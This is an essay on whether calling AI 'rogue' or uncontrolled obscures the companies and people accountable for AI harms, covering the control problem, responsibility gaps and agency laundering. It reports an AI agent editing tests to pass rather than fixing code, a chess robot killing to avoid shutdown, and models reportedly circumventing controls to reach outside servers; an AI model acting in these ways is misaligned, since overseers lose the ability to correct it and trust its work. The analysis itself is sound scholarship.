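# Does talk of uncontrolled AI hide the people responsible for AI harms?

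## The control problem and the objection to it

The control problem is how to ensure that a highly capable AI system does what its makers intend, and that people can still correct or stop it. A few researchers began writing about it in the 2000s, and it is now a large part of AI safety. Scholars in AI ethics and in science and technology studies, and many journalists, object to the language used to discuss it. They argue that saying an AI system "escapes" or "goes rogue" makes it sound like a culprit and leaves out the companies, states and employers who built the system and put it to use.

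A case from the turn of 2026 shows what they mean. In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs there, to undress women in photographs. On 28 December Grok produced an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing because a user had asked for one. A reporter could put the episode in either of these ways:

- Grok generated a sexualised image of two girls and then apologised for it.
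- xAI released a chatbot that would make sexualised images of children, and met reporters' questions with an automated reply.

Someone who reads only the Grok version learns nothing about xAI and will probably believe in an apology that nobody made. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that Grok generated the apology at a user's request and that xAI did not post it. Newsweek still ran a headline in which Grok apologised, and Reuters ran one in which Grok "says" that safeguards had lapsed. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age, contrasts these headlines with xAI's only reply to Reuters, an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) made the same complaint and also criticised the Daily Beast.

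The xAI version is also incomplete. It leaves out the users, who typed the requests in bulk. Fortune (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a nonprofit, had examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January, and had found a person who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2% of them, or about 400. The xAI version also doesn't explain why Grok's safeguards let such requests through or whether anyone at the company foresaw this, which an engineer would need to know to fix the problem.

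Agent wording makes the AI system the doer of an act, as in "Grok apologised" or "the AI went rogue". It is hard to avoid altogether. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* recommends headlines such as "Musk's AI Company Refuses Comment After Chatbot Generates Child Abuse Images", which still makes the chatbot the doer. The article mainly objects to verbs like "apologise" and "admit", which fit only someone who can answer for what they did. Applying them to a chatbot is anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human traits such as intention or feeling to something that is not human.

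The developer builds an AI system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers or users did not intend. The Grok images look mostly like misuse, since users got the images they wanted. Whether they also count as misalignment depends on what xAI intended. That is not obvious, because the company built Grok to be "less restricted" than its competitors and had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexually suggestive content the summer before. The control problem is about misalignment, especially in systems so capable that nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. Nothing suggests that xAI was unable to switch off Grok's image feature.

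### Why early writers put control before misuse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote one of the first long treatments of the control problem. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the observation that few people would push a button that they knew would destroy the world. Yudkowsky is therefore concerned that someone will push such a button, confident that it does something else. The draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006) explains that this could happen with AI if researchers keep adding algorithms that work, without deeply understanding how the combined system works, and assume that the result will be friendly. He argues that people can survive not knowing how to build a friendly AI if they know that they don't know, and that catastrophe comes from mistakenly believing that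 they do.

He roughly divided the possible mistakes into technical and philosophical failures. In a technical failure, the system does not work the way its builders think it does. In a philosophical failure, they have built the wrong thing, so it would help nobody even if it worked. He illustrated technical failure with a story, which he said may be apocryphal, about a neural network the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on the researchers' own photographs but no better than chance on the Pentagon's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny days.

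Every failure in this scheme is a failure by developers, who choose to turn the system on. The control problem, in this early form, therefore did not excuse them; if anything, it implied that their overconfidence could kill everyone. But the scheme does not explain why they might be overconfident. It describes researchers who are sincere but wrong, and it leaves out investors and launch dates, which a critic can fairly say are the things a regulator could do something about.

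In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem as a kind of principal–agent problem. Economists use that term when one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from hers and who knows things she does not. A summary of the book, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of a buyer who pays someone to view houses and cannot tell how many he viewed. Bostrom found two such problems in an AI project. The first is between the sponsors who pay for the project and the developers who carry it out. The second is between the project and the AI system it creates, and he used the name "control problem" only for this one.

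He had three reasons for concentrating on the system. First, sponsors have long dealt with wayward employees and can use background checks, version control and independent auditors, but nobody has established methods for controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers. Second, engineers can test most technologies in a laboratory and then in small trials, but a system that can plan might behave well only until the trials end. Third, a control method has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because it may be too late to impose one afterwards.

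These arguments rest on novelty and timing, and they do not settle who would deserve the blame. Bostrom also saw danger in the human problem. He wrote that safeguards against disloyal or careless staff cost money and slow the work, and that a project in a close race might skimp on them, with potentially catastrophic results.

But Bostrom's distinction leaves out the relation between the project and the public, which is where most of the critics' examples belong. In both of his problems, success means that the sponsor or the project gets what it wants, so a company that gets exactly what it wants at other people's expense has solved both.

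The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell gave the same ordering in a more popular form in a 2014 warning. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes them as saying that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". This makes the question of who controls AI sound temporary. But somebody will decide whether to build and release the system that may prove uncontrollable, and that decision depends on who is in charge as much as any earlier one does.

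### Cause, blame and legal accountability

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which has at least three meanings. Suppose a mechanic at a delivery firm signs off a van without checking the brakes. The brakes fail, and the driver, through no fault of his own, hits a cyclist. The driver has causal responsibility, which means contributing to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. The mechanic is morally to blame, and perhaps so is a manager who allowed him five minutes per van. The firm will probably have to pay, because the law commonly holds employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome, accept blame or sanction for it, and repair it. Legal accountability is the part of that duty that a court or regulator can enforce.

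A newspaper that wrote "Van hits cyclist" would identify the cause correctly without saying anything false about the mechanic. Whether readers would then forget to ask about him is a separate, empirical question.

AI can separate the three further. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece, notes that prosecutors cannot charge software because it is not a legal person. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, includes an offence of intentional or knowing access, and a company whose system surprised it can say that it neither knew of the access nor intended it. McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* reports that legal experts think liability is clear in some cases, but that courts have not fully tested how existing law applies where intent and knowledge are hard to prove. In the worst version of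 this problem, which philosophers call the responsibility gap, no person seems to meet the conditions for blame for a harm because a machine acted in ways nobody controlled or foresaw.

### Four claims in one objection

People usually make the objection to agent wording all in one breath. It contains four claims, and they need different evidence.

The misdescription claim is that agent wording gives a false account of what caused a harm. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, makes this claim about OpenAI models that had got into Australian and US government databases. He argues that "rogue" is the wrong word for what they did because AI cannot take independent actions and OpenAI does not appear to have restricted these agents from reaching outside servers. Whether software can act at all is a philosophical question, but logs, permissions and instructions can show whether anyone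 had restricted the agents. The claim is stronger if the records show a system doing what a person told it to do, or left it free to do, and weaker if they show it getting round a barrier by means that nobody had asked for. The answer may well differ from case to case. Common Dreams reports, for example, that OpenAI acknowledged its models had circumvented controls in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

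The blame claim is that agent wording leads people to blame developers and deployers less. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* states this as fact and supports it with headlines, but headlines are evidence of what reporters wrote, and the claim is about what readers conclude. An experiment could test it by randomly assigning people to read one of two versions of the same story, one with the AI as the subject of the sentences and one with the company, and then asking how much blame the company deserves. If readers of the AI version blame the company less, the claim is right, at least for that story. If both groups blame the company equally, that would count against the claim, even if readers of the AI version also blame the AI, because people can blame the AI without blaming the company any less.

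The liability claim is that describing AI as an agent helps companies and states escape legal or political consequences. A judge accepting "the AI did it" as a defence, or a regulator dropping an inquiry on that ground, would be strong evidence for this. Laws that bar the defence count against the claim. According to Common Dreams, California's AB 316 stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

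To support the liability claim, the evidence has to show that the wording itself made a difference. If a company escapes a hacking charge because the statute requires intent, it would have escaped even if every newspaper had written "OpenAI hacked". The wording may also sometimes have the opposite effect. McCabe describes an unlikely coalition that wants AI companies held legally responsible when their systems "go rogue", so he sums up the case against the companies with the phrase that supposedly shields them.

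The attention claim is that concern about uncontrolled AI draws attention and money away from harms people are causing now. It was central to a statement that DAIR (2023), a research institute, published in reply to an open letter on pausing AI. In a recent version, *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) argues that talk of AI's unprecedented power stokes the kind of awe that gets funding, and that industry leaders have encouraged it for years to their own benefit. Counts of news stories, policy documents and grants over time could provide evidence for or against the claim. If it is true, coverage or funding of present harms should fall, or grow more slowly than it otherwise would have, when concern about control rises. If the two rise together, that is weak evidence against the claim, because something else may be raising both. Houser concedes that the latest wave of alarm has led more lawmakers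 to talk seriously about regulation.

### Who presses the objection and who resists it

The critics come mostly from AI ethics, science and technology studies and the press. By autumn 2026 their argument had reached advice for journalists. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) tells reporters how to avoid hyping the supposed humanity of machines. Resistance comes mainly from AI safety researchers, who think that a system's unintended behaviour needs explaining regardless of who is held responsible for it. It also comes from AI companies, which have an obvious interest in the outcome. McCabe reports that they warn that unpredictable models make responsibility harder to assign, and critics can cite this warning as an example of what they object to.

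The camps overlap more than the tone of the argument suggests. Yudkowsky spent the opening section of his chapter attacking anthropomorphism. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil in which people heard stories about Uncomp, a computer with sensors covering every part of the earth, and gave it human limitations when they retold them. Brookings describes AI models as tools that do nothing unless humans tell them to, a description any critic of the word "rogue" could accept, but it also calls misalignment a real and unsolved problem. It advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms, partly because it judged in July 2025 that systems capable of threatening people were still remote. A reader who thinks that judgement no longer holds can reject it and still accept the rest.

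## Arguments that machine agency hides human decisions

Critics of the word "rogue" extend an argument that philosophers first made about ordinary software. In her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined why nobody seemed to answer for the harm when computer systems failed. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer had reused code from earlier models, had left out hardware locks that had caught such errors, and at first insisted that the machine could not have caused an overdose.

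Nissenbaum started from a common account of blame, on which a person is to blame for a harm if she helped to cause it and was at fault, for instance because she was careless. She then described four barriers to blaming anyone for what a computer does. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), with Nissenbaum among them, restated the four in an article on machine learning:

- Many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the outcome.
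- Bugs: developers shrug off responsibility by suggesting that all software has errors.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the computer, as though it were capable of moral action.
- Ownership without liability: companies own the software and profit from it, but do not have to answer for the harm it does.

Only blaming the computer as a scapegoat involves describing it as an agent. A software company could describe a fatal error with its own engineers as the subject of every sentence and still point out that dozens of people had worked on the program, that bugs are unavoidable, and that the customer had signed a licence limiting the company's liability.

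Blaming the computer is convincing because it is partly true. When a bank clerk says that the computer charged a customer twice, it probably did. But a customer who accepts this answer may never ask who wrote the billing program or who decided not to test it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* counts Nissenbaum among the writers who tried to turn attention from legal liability back to answerability. She also proposed two legal changes that don't depend on how people talk about computers. She wanted an explicit standard of care for software development, and strict liability for some kinds of software, which means the producer pays for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness.

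### People as part of the system

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) applied the objection to talk about future AI. They argued that AI researchers suffer from "sociotechnical blindness", meaning that they overlook the people involved in an AI system and the decisions those people have to make for it to exist. They proposed dividing what people call "AI" into computational artefacts and AI systems. A computational artefact is a program, perhaps with sensors and moving parts. An AI system is the artefact together with the people who launch it, monitor it and use its output, and the institutions that give the output a meaning. For example, a drone that can select targets is an artefact. A drone strike also requires people to decide when to launch the drone and when to call it back, and it counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one.

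Johnson and Verdicchio accepted that artefacts can be autonomous, but only in a modest sense. Suppose a program buys shares in whichever company scores best on fixed criteria, and two companies tie. The designers could make the program stop and ask its user, or choose by a rule or a random number. In this sense, a program that chooses without asking is more autonomous, because it determines what to do while running, without human intervention. They thought that non-experts hear "autonomous" in the sense that applies to people, and so imagine a machine with free will and interests of its own, but they offered no survey or experiment as evidence.

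Johnson and Verdicchio mainly criticized a thought experiment by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro about a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro concluded that the robot would kill to avoid being unplugged, because being unplugged would stop it playing and nothing in its goal counts against murder. Johnson and Verdicchio replied that a robot can play chess without being able to detect and attack a human body, so if it has that ability, somebody gave it that ability. They argued that its goal also ultimately came from a human choice, because it was set either by a programmer or by another machine that somebody designed. A designer who released the robot knowing that it would keep playing no matter what would be irresponsible.

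Pointing out that somebody gave the robot its abilities doesn't really answer Omohundro, who was asking what a machine with that goal and those abilities would do. It could still kill people. But his story leaves out the decision to give it those abilities, which a safety engineer would want to know about, because withholding a gun is the easiest way to stop a chess robot from shooting people.

Johnson and Verdicchio also worried that public fear of uncontrollable AI might hold back AI research, a motive many later critics don't share. Their example suggests that people can object to talk of uncontrollable AI without being hostile to those who build it.

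### Committees, algorithms and operators

Overlooking the people responsible may be an innocent mistake. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Rubel, Castro and Pham described a worse practice, agency laundering, which they considered a moral wrong in its own right. They named it after money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of a legitimate business.

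Their model case has no computer in it. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself, but she doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it, so she hands the decision to a committee of people who she knows want it gone. When the colleagues complain, she tells them that it was the committee's decision. In general, on this account, someone launders her agency when five things are true:

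1. She is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. She makes sure that something else, which may be a process, a person or an organisation, plays a causal part in it.
3. She presents that other thing as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how much she herself contributed to what happened.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for events that she is responsible for.

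The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Suppose the head of department set up the committee because she believes in running the department democratically, even though she could guess how it would vote. Her colleagues could then fairly ask her to explain only why she delegated the decision, and she could do so. Rubel and colleagues do not count this as laundering.

Rubel and colleagues count Facebook's handling of a 2017 scandal as laundering. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica found that they could aim advertisements at a category of users called "Jew hater", which Facebook's software had generated from people's profiles. The software also suggested further categories to make the audience bigger. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that the company had never intended or foreseen this use. Rubel and colleagues think that was no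 doubt true, but they still call it laundering because her reply did not account for Facebook's choice to sell advertising with as little human checking as possible.

Rubel and colleagues' discussion of Uber, the ride-hailing company, shows how narrow their idea of laundering is. Uber's app reminds drivers when they are close to their earnings goal, to keep them on the road. Critics call this manipulative, but Uber has openly explained why it does it, so Rubel and colleagues do not see it as laundering. The app also tells drivers when to expect "surge" prices, which do not always materialise. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, said that the market set these prices and the company did not. This does look like laundering to Rubel and colleagues, because Uber designed the pricing system and then spoke of it as a fact about the outside world. Kalanick shifted responsibility to the market without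 describing any software as having a mind.

"Our model went rogue" may or may not be laundering by this standard. An incident report could make the model the subject of every sentence and still account for the company's part, if it also explained what access the staff gave the model, what warnings they had and why they went ahead. A report that mentioned only "an issue in our evaluation pipeline" would not account for the company's part, even though its wording avoids anthropomorphism.

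Unlike the head of department, who knew how the committee would vote and only pretended the outcome was open, a developer may not know what its model will do. That doesn't necessarily excuse the developer. Rubel and colleagues hold a company responsible for what it could reasonably have found out as well as for what it knew.

People can also shift blame onto another person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator protects the technology by taking the blame for a system that other people designed and that she could barely control. One of Elish's cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which a relief valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve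 had been signaled to close, so the operators believed that it had closed, and much of the blame fell on them. Another was the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, so in a crisis the pilots had to fly by hand an aircraft that normally flew itself.

Elish's cases are a problem for the advice to name a human instead of the machine. "Operator error" names a human, but it hides the designers of the control panel better than "the valve stuck" does. The AI equivalent would be to blame an employee for approving an AI system's request without mentioning that she had to approve three hundred such requests a day.

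### Turning the argument on the control problem

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang criticized fears of superintelligence on similar grounds in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Elon Musk had described an AI told to pick strawberries that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that something that pursues one goal regardless of the harm to everyone else resembles a technology company. He thought executives imagine superintelligence this way because they run their businesses this way. He also found it ironic that people wanted to teach machines ethics when society had failed to teach corporations any.

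Chiang's explanation of why executives are afraid is a guess about their psychology, and even a correct guess wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken. His comparison can also support the people he was criticising. A corporation may do things in pursuit of profit that few of the people in it would have chosen, even though most of them wish nobody any harm. If that can happen with a person at every step, it is hard to see why it couldn't happen with software. The comparison is more useful as a description of a system that harms the public while doing just what its owners want, which is the possibility that Bostrom's two principal–agent problems left out.

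DAIR made the complaint about language explicit in its 2023 statement, which answered a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and referred to "powerful digital minds". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote DAIR's statement. They had also written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". They argued that such language makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text, so that they trust it too readily and misattribute agency to it. They wrote that accountability belongs to the systems' builders. They also objected to the letter's suggestion that society must adapt to what AI will bring, because in their view the race to build bigger models was only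 "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

The letter only partly fits DAIR's objection. It mentioned digital minds, but its signatories also asked the people who run AI laboratories to stop some of their work. DAIR even quoted with approval the letter's line that such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders", which made clear that people were making them.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, examines an earlier decision, the one to pursue artificial general intelligence at all. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose ideals they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that these movements drive the effort to build general AI, and that the builders talk about safety and benefiting humanity to evade accountability for harm they are already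 causing.

Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that researchers should build systems for defined tasks. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays because she knows what it is for and under what conditions it has to work. Nobody can specify these things for a system meant to do everything, so nobody can test it properly.

An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true, and many people who worry about control belong to none of the seven movements. But Gebru and Torres's engineering argument does not depend on the history. It is close to Yudkowsky's fear that developers would switch on something they did not understand. In 2008 he wanted developers to learn how to build a friendly AI first, while Gebru and Torres would rather they built something else.

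### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole argument from human choices to misleading words. A fair reconstruction might go like this:

1. AI systems act only through human choices, because people decide to build them, how to train them, what to connect them to and when to release them.
2. The people who make those choices are accountable for what the systems do.
3. Agent wording makes the system the doer and leaves those people out.
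4. Readers who are told only about the system tend not to think about the people behind it.
5. So agent wording hides the choices of people who are accountable for the harm.

The claim that AI systems act only through human choices is true in the sense that no AI system would exist or run without those choices. But people can easily conclude from this, falsely, that the choices determine what the system will do.

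Johnson and Verdicchio granted that nobody can predict exactly how a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, will move around a room, but argued that anyone can predict it won't climb the walls, because it lacks the parts to do so. They made a similar point about a chatbot that Microsoft took offline after it had learned racial slurs from Twitter users. Its designers didn't foresee what it would tweet, but it could only tweet and would not have learned to do something else, such as use internet banking.

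This argument works well for systems that can do only a few things. By 2026, developers were giving AI models a command line and an internet connection, which let the models attempt most of what a programmer can do at a keyboard. Such a model still can't climb walls, but that limit doesn't rule out computer break-ins.

Training further weakens the link between choice and behaviour. Johnson and Verdicchio insisted that a robot can pull a trigger only if its program contains the instruction, but they accepted that the instruction might get there "indirectly", through machine learning. Developers who train a neural network choose the data and the measure of success. An automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network, none of them picked by a person, until the network scores well. In Yudkowsky's tank story, the researchers made every decision in the project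 but ended up with a cloud detector that none of them had decided to build.

A designer's choice to build a system does not determine what the system will do. This weakens critics' claim that the designer chose the behaviour, but it doesn't help the designer either. If a company can't predict what its model will do with an internet connection, its decision to connect the model becomes harder to defend.

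Johnson and Verdicchio support the premise about accountability in roughly this way. They reject the idea of a responsibility gap because, they say, releasing a robot that can hurt people is a human act, and the people who release it are responsible for the consequences. This is too sweeping, since a kitchen knife can hurt people too, and its maker isn't to blame for every stabbing. The premise is more believable with the condition that Rubel and colleagues attach, that the people held responsible could reasonably have found out about the danger. It also has to identify the right people, which is difficult when many people built the system and someone else was operating it.

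Describing a machine as an agent plainly leaves the people responsible out of that sentence, but it needn't hide them over a whole page. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves write about a trading program that buys shares and a garden sprinkler that "will see to it" that the soil stays moist, and readers of their article will still know that such things have designers.

Wording that doesn't personify AI, such as the passive voice, can hide people just as well. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend plainer language about AI, but they warn that replacing "learned" with "was trained" is not enough, because either phrase can obscure the developers and their choices. Even "xAI released a chatbot" treats a company as a single agent and doesn't mention who approved the release. Critics would have a stronger case if they objected to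 reports that never mention the people responsible, whatever verbs the reports use.

Some critics make the stronger claim that AI has no agency, so wording that treats it as an agent is false. Higgins, for example, claims that AI cannot take independent actions. The argument above doesn't depend on this. In the story about the university department, the committee members have as much agency as anyone, and the head of department still launders hers through them. Laundering even requires the committee to have made a real difference to the outcome, since otherwise she would have nothing to hide behind. The critics need only show that an AI system's agency, if it has any, does not excuse the people who made it.

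Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool", which fits this weaker position, for AI systems that pursue goals with a degree of independence. They accept that some systems do this, but see no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentions people ascribe to them. The term allows for autonomous action without implying that the tool could be to blame for it.

Critics who rest their case on AI having no agency take an unnecessary risk. If philosophers and engineers one day agreed that some AI system had an important kind of agency, these critics would seem to have lost the argument about accountability too, even though the company's decisions had not changed. Johnson and Verdicchio take this risk because they tie their case to the kind of computing that existed in 2017 and say only that it is unknown whether radically different kinds are possible.

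Conceptual analysis cannot establish the remaining claim, that readers overlook people whom a description leaves out. In 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, raised a version of this claim in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They warned that when people see a chatbot as human-like, accountability may shift from its developers to the chatbot itself. A developer's staff had no obvious reason to invent this concern, but they were predicting an effect and did not test for it.

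Five years later, the evidence was still thin. Freire and colleagues, whose review appeared in September 2026, list distorted responsibility among 21 concerns about anthropomorphism. They say that in extreme cases companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", but they support this possibility mainly with other people's conceptual arguments. They also cite an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which whether an AI system was described as an agent or an instrument affected how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators. But they acknowledge that few of the studies they reviewed directly varied the framing, so its causal effect is hard to estimate. Much of the other evidence comes from short experimental tasks, or from studies that measured people only once and can't show what caused what.

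Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view more systematically in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*. They searched five databases and three preprint repositories in October 2025 and included 22 studies. Most discussed risks, and few connected observed effects on users with advice about design or regulation.

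Both reviews deal mainly with chatbots and their users. The critics' claim is about people who read that an AI system has done something terrible, so the reviews' results may not apply to it. Even among chatbot users, small changes in wording have uneven effects. Freire and colleagues report that in a study by Cohn and colleagues, people did not see a system as more human overall when it called itself "I" instead of "the system".

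## Replies that agency and accountability are separate questions

Suppose a dog bites a postman who stepped between it and its food, after its owner left the gate open. The food explains the bite, and knowing about it may help the next postman avoid one. The owner should still pay because she left the gate open, and nobody thinks that mentioning the food excuses her.

Many people who describe AI systems as agents would reply to the critics that agency and accountability are separate questions. The first is why a system did something, and answering it helps people predict or prevent the behaviour. The second is which person or company must answer for it. On this view, answering one question does not settle the other, so an engineer can say what a system was trying to do without excusing the company that released it.

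### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained how talk of goals can be useful even when nobody knows whether the thing described has a mind. Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program. In practice she will do much better by assuming that the computer wants to win and looking for its best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. His method, which the online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals.

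The only test of the intentional stance is whether its predictions come true. Lancaster University's course page *The Intentional Stance* explains that it does not matter for this purpose whether the system "really" has beliefs or plans. A chess player can say that the computer wants to protect its queen without implying that it would be sad to lose her or could be guilty of anything.

The same method works on AI agents. Suppose a company gives an agent a program that fails its tests, tells it to make the tests pass, and lets it edit them. An engineer who asks what would best serve that goal will see that the agent may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Someone who thinks that software only carries out instructions could easily miss this, since nobody told the agent to change the tests. The engineer's way of talking also makes the company look worse, because if anyone could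 have worked out from the goal what the agent might do, the company can hardly say that the result was unforeseeable.

This argument defends only some agent wording. Someone who took "Grok apologised" seriously would expect Grok to behave better next time, but a few sentences of regret generated at a user's request give no reason to expect that. "The AI went rogue" doesn't mention a goal, so it predicts very little. After an incident, it is also easy to think of a goal that fits whatever the system did, but a goal chosen that way hasn't yet predicted anything.

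### Tigers and employees

The law has long made people pay for harm that they did not choose to cause. In England and the United States, someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if she took every care to contain it. The rule exists because nobody can be sure what a tiger will do and the keeper chose to bring one among her neighbours, so she cannot use the tiger's independence as a defence.

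Employees are a harder test because they have full human agency. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, point out that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. A firm that hires a driver without checking that she has a licence may have to pay if she runs someone over, even though she was driving and the victim could sue her too. So even if an AI system had as much agency as an adult human, a company could still be at fault for deploying it.

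Both comparisons have some gaps. The rule about tigers makes the keeper liable, and the keeper of an AI looks more like its deployer than its developer, who is closer to the breeder. Employers often escape liability when an employee goes on what judges call a "frolic of his own", such as taking the firm's van to visit a friend. A company could argue that its model was on a frolic when it broke into somebody else's server. So people can be liable for what another agent does, but that agent's independence may still matter in court.

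### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers have argued that using a learning machine doesn't necessarily make someone responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. He argued that an operating manual passes control of a machine from the manufacturer to the operator, because she can learn from it what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes in normal use, the manufacturer is responsible. However, a machine that keeps learning after its sale changes its own rules as it runs, so no manual can describe its behavior, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can know what it will do next.

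One of Matthias's examples is based on AIBO, a robot dog sold by Sony that could learn new movements. He imagined an advanced version that learns to save its battery by galloping, then injures a child while galloping round the apartment. Nobody at Sony programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias suggested that perhaps nobody could justly be held responsible. He also thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up learning machines, so it would have to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

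Two of Matthias's footnotes weaken his argument. One concerns a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Matthias allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he called this "a different point". It is the main point for the compatibility reply, because the manufacturer controlled the sale. In the other footnote he set statistics aside, arguing that knowing how well 97% of lifts perform does not guarantee that a particular lift will work. But a drug company can know roughly how many patients a drug will harm without knowing which ones, and people expect it to act on that number.

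Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, made the problem much harder. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread its orders, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow explained that he was describing its reasons from an observer's point of view, using Dennett's intentional stance, and that inside the machine they might be only the result of a calculation.

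He then considered whom to try for the war crime:

- **The programmers.** If they warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. And the more the aircraft can make choices of its own, the less the programmers could have predicted or controlled this one. Sparrow compared them to the parents of children who have left home.
- **The commanding officer.** If the aircraft were merely unreliable, she would be responsible, just as she would be for an artillery shell that landed in the wrong place. But if it really chooses its own targets, she would go to prison for a choice that she didn't control.
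- **The aircraft.** An army could dismantle it, but Sparrow thought this would not be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling.

Sparrow concluded that sending such weapons into battle would be unethical, because in a just war someone must be able to answer for the deaths. He noted that the most serious defence he knew of the opposite view, that machines could be morally responsible, came from Dennett. Taking the intentional stance towards a machine does not imply that it is guilty, but Dennett was open to the possibility that some machine might be.

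Matthias and Sparrow are better evidence for the critics than any headline, because both argued that a machine's independence makes it unfair to blame people for what it does. The compatibility reply says nobody has to draw that conclusion, but the critics didn't invent it. Sparrow's argument is still a poor excuse for a company, because it implies that the company should never have released the product.

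### Duties that come with releasing a machine

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argued that these gaps are much rarer than other philosophers had thought. He pointed out that unpredictability alone is no excuse. Someone who switches on a dangerous device run by a randomising algorithm, knowing that she can neither predict nor control it, is responsible for the harm it does. A real gap would require a machine that acts independently of people, and he thought that self-driving cars and military robots do not, because people give them their goals, supervise them, and can stop them or update their software.

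He compared the arrangement to a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult planned the robbery and would step in if anything went wrong, so the adult is responsible. For machines, the difficult question is which person has the adult's role. In 2016, after one of its test cars hit a bus, Google accepted "some responsibility". After a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that year, killing the man inside the car, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm suggested asking who could have stopped the car, who was in a better position to monitor it, who understood how it worked, and whose preferences it was following.

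Sparrow also compared machines to armed children, but reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote that when child soldiers kill civilians, nobody is in control and nobody is responsible for the deaths. This seems wrong about the commander, who surely has to answer for sending children to fight. But Sparrow's case is closer to misalignment than Nyholm's is. In Nyholm's case, the robber wants the bank's money and the child gets it for him, whereas a child soldier may kill someone the commander wanted alive. To hold the commander responsible for that death, we have to appeal to his decision to arm the child.

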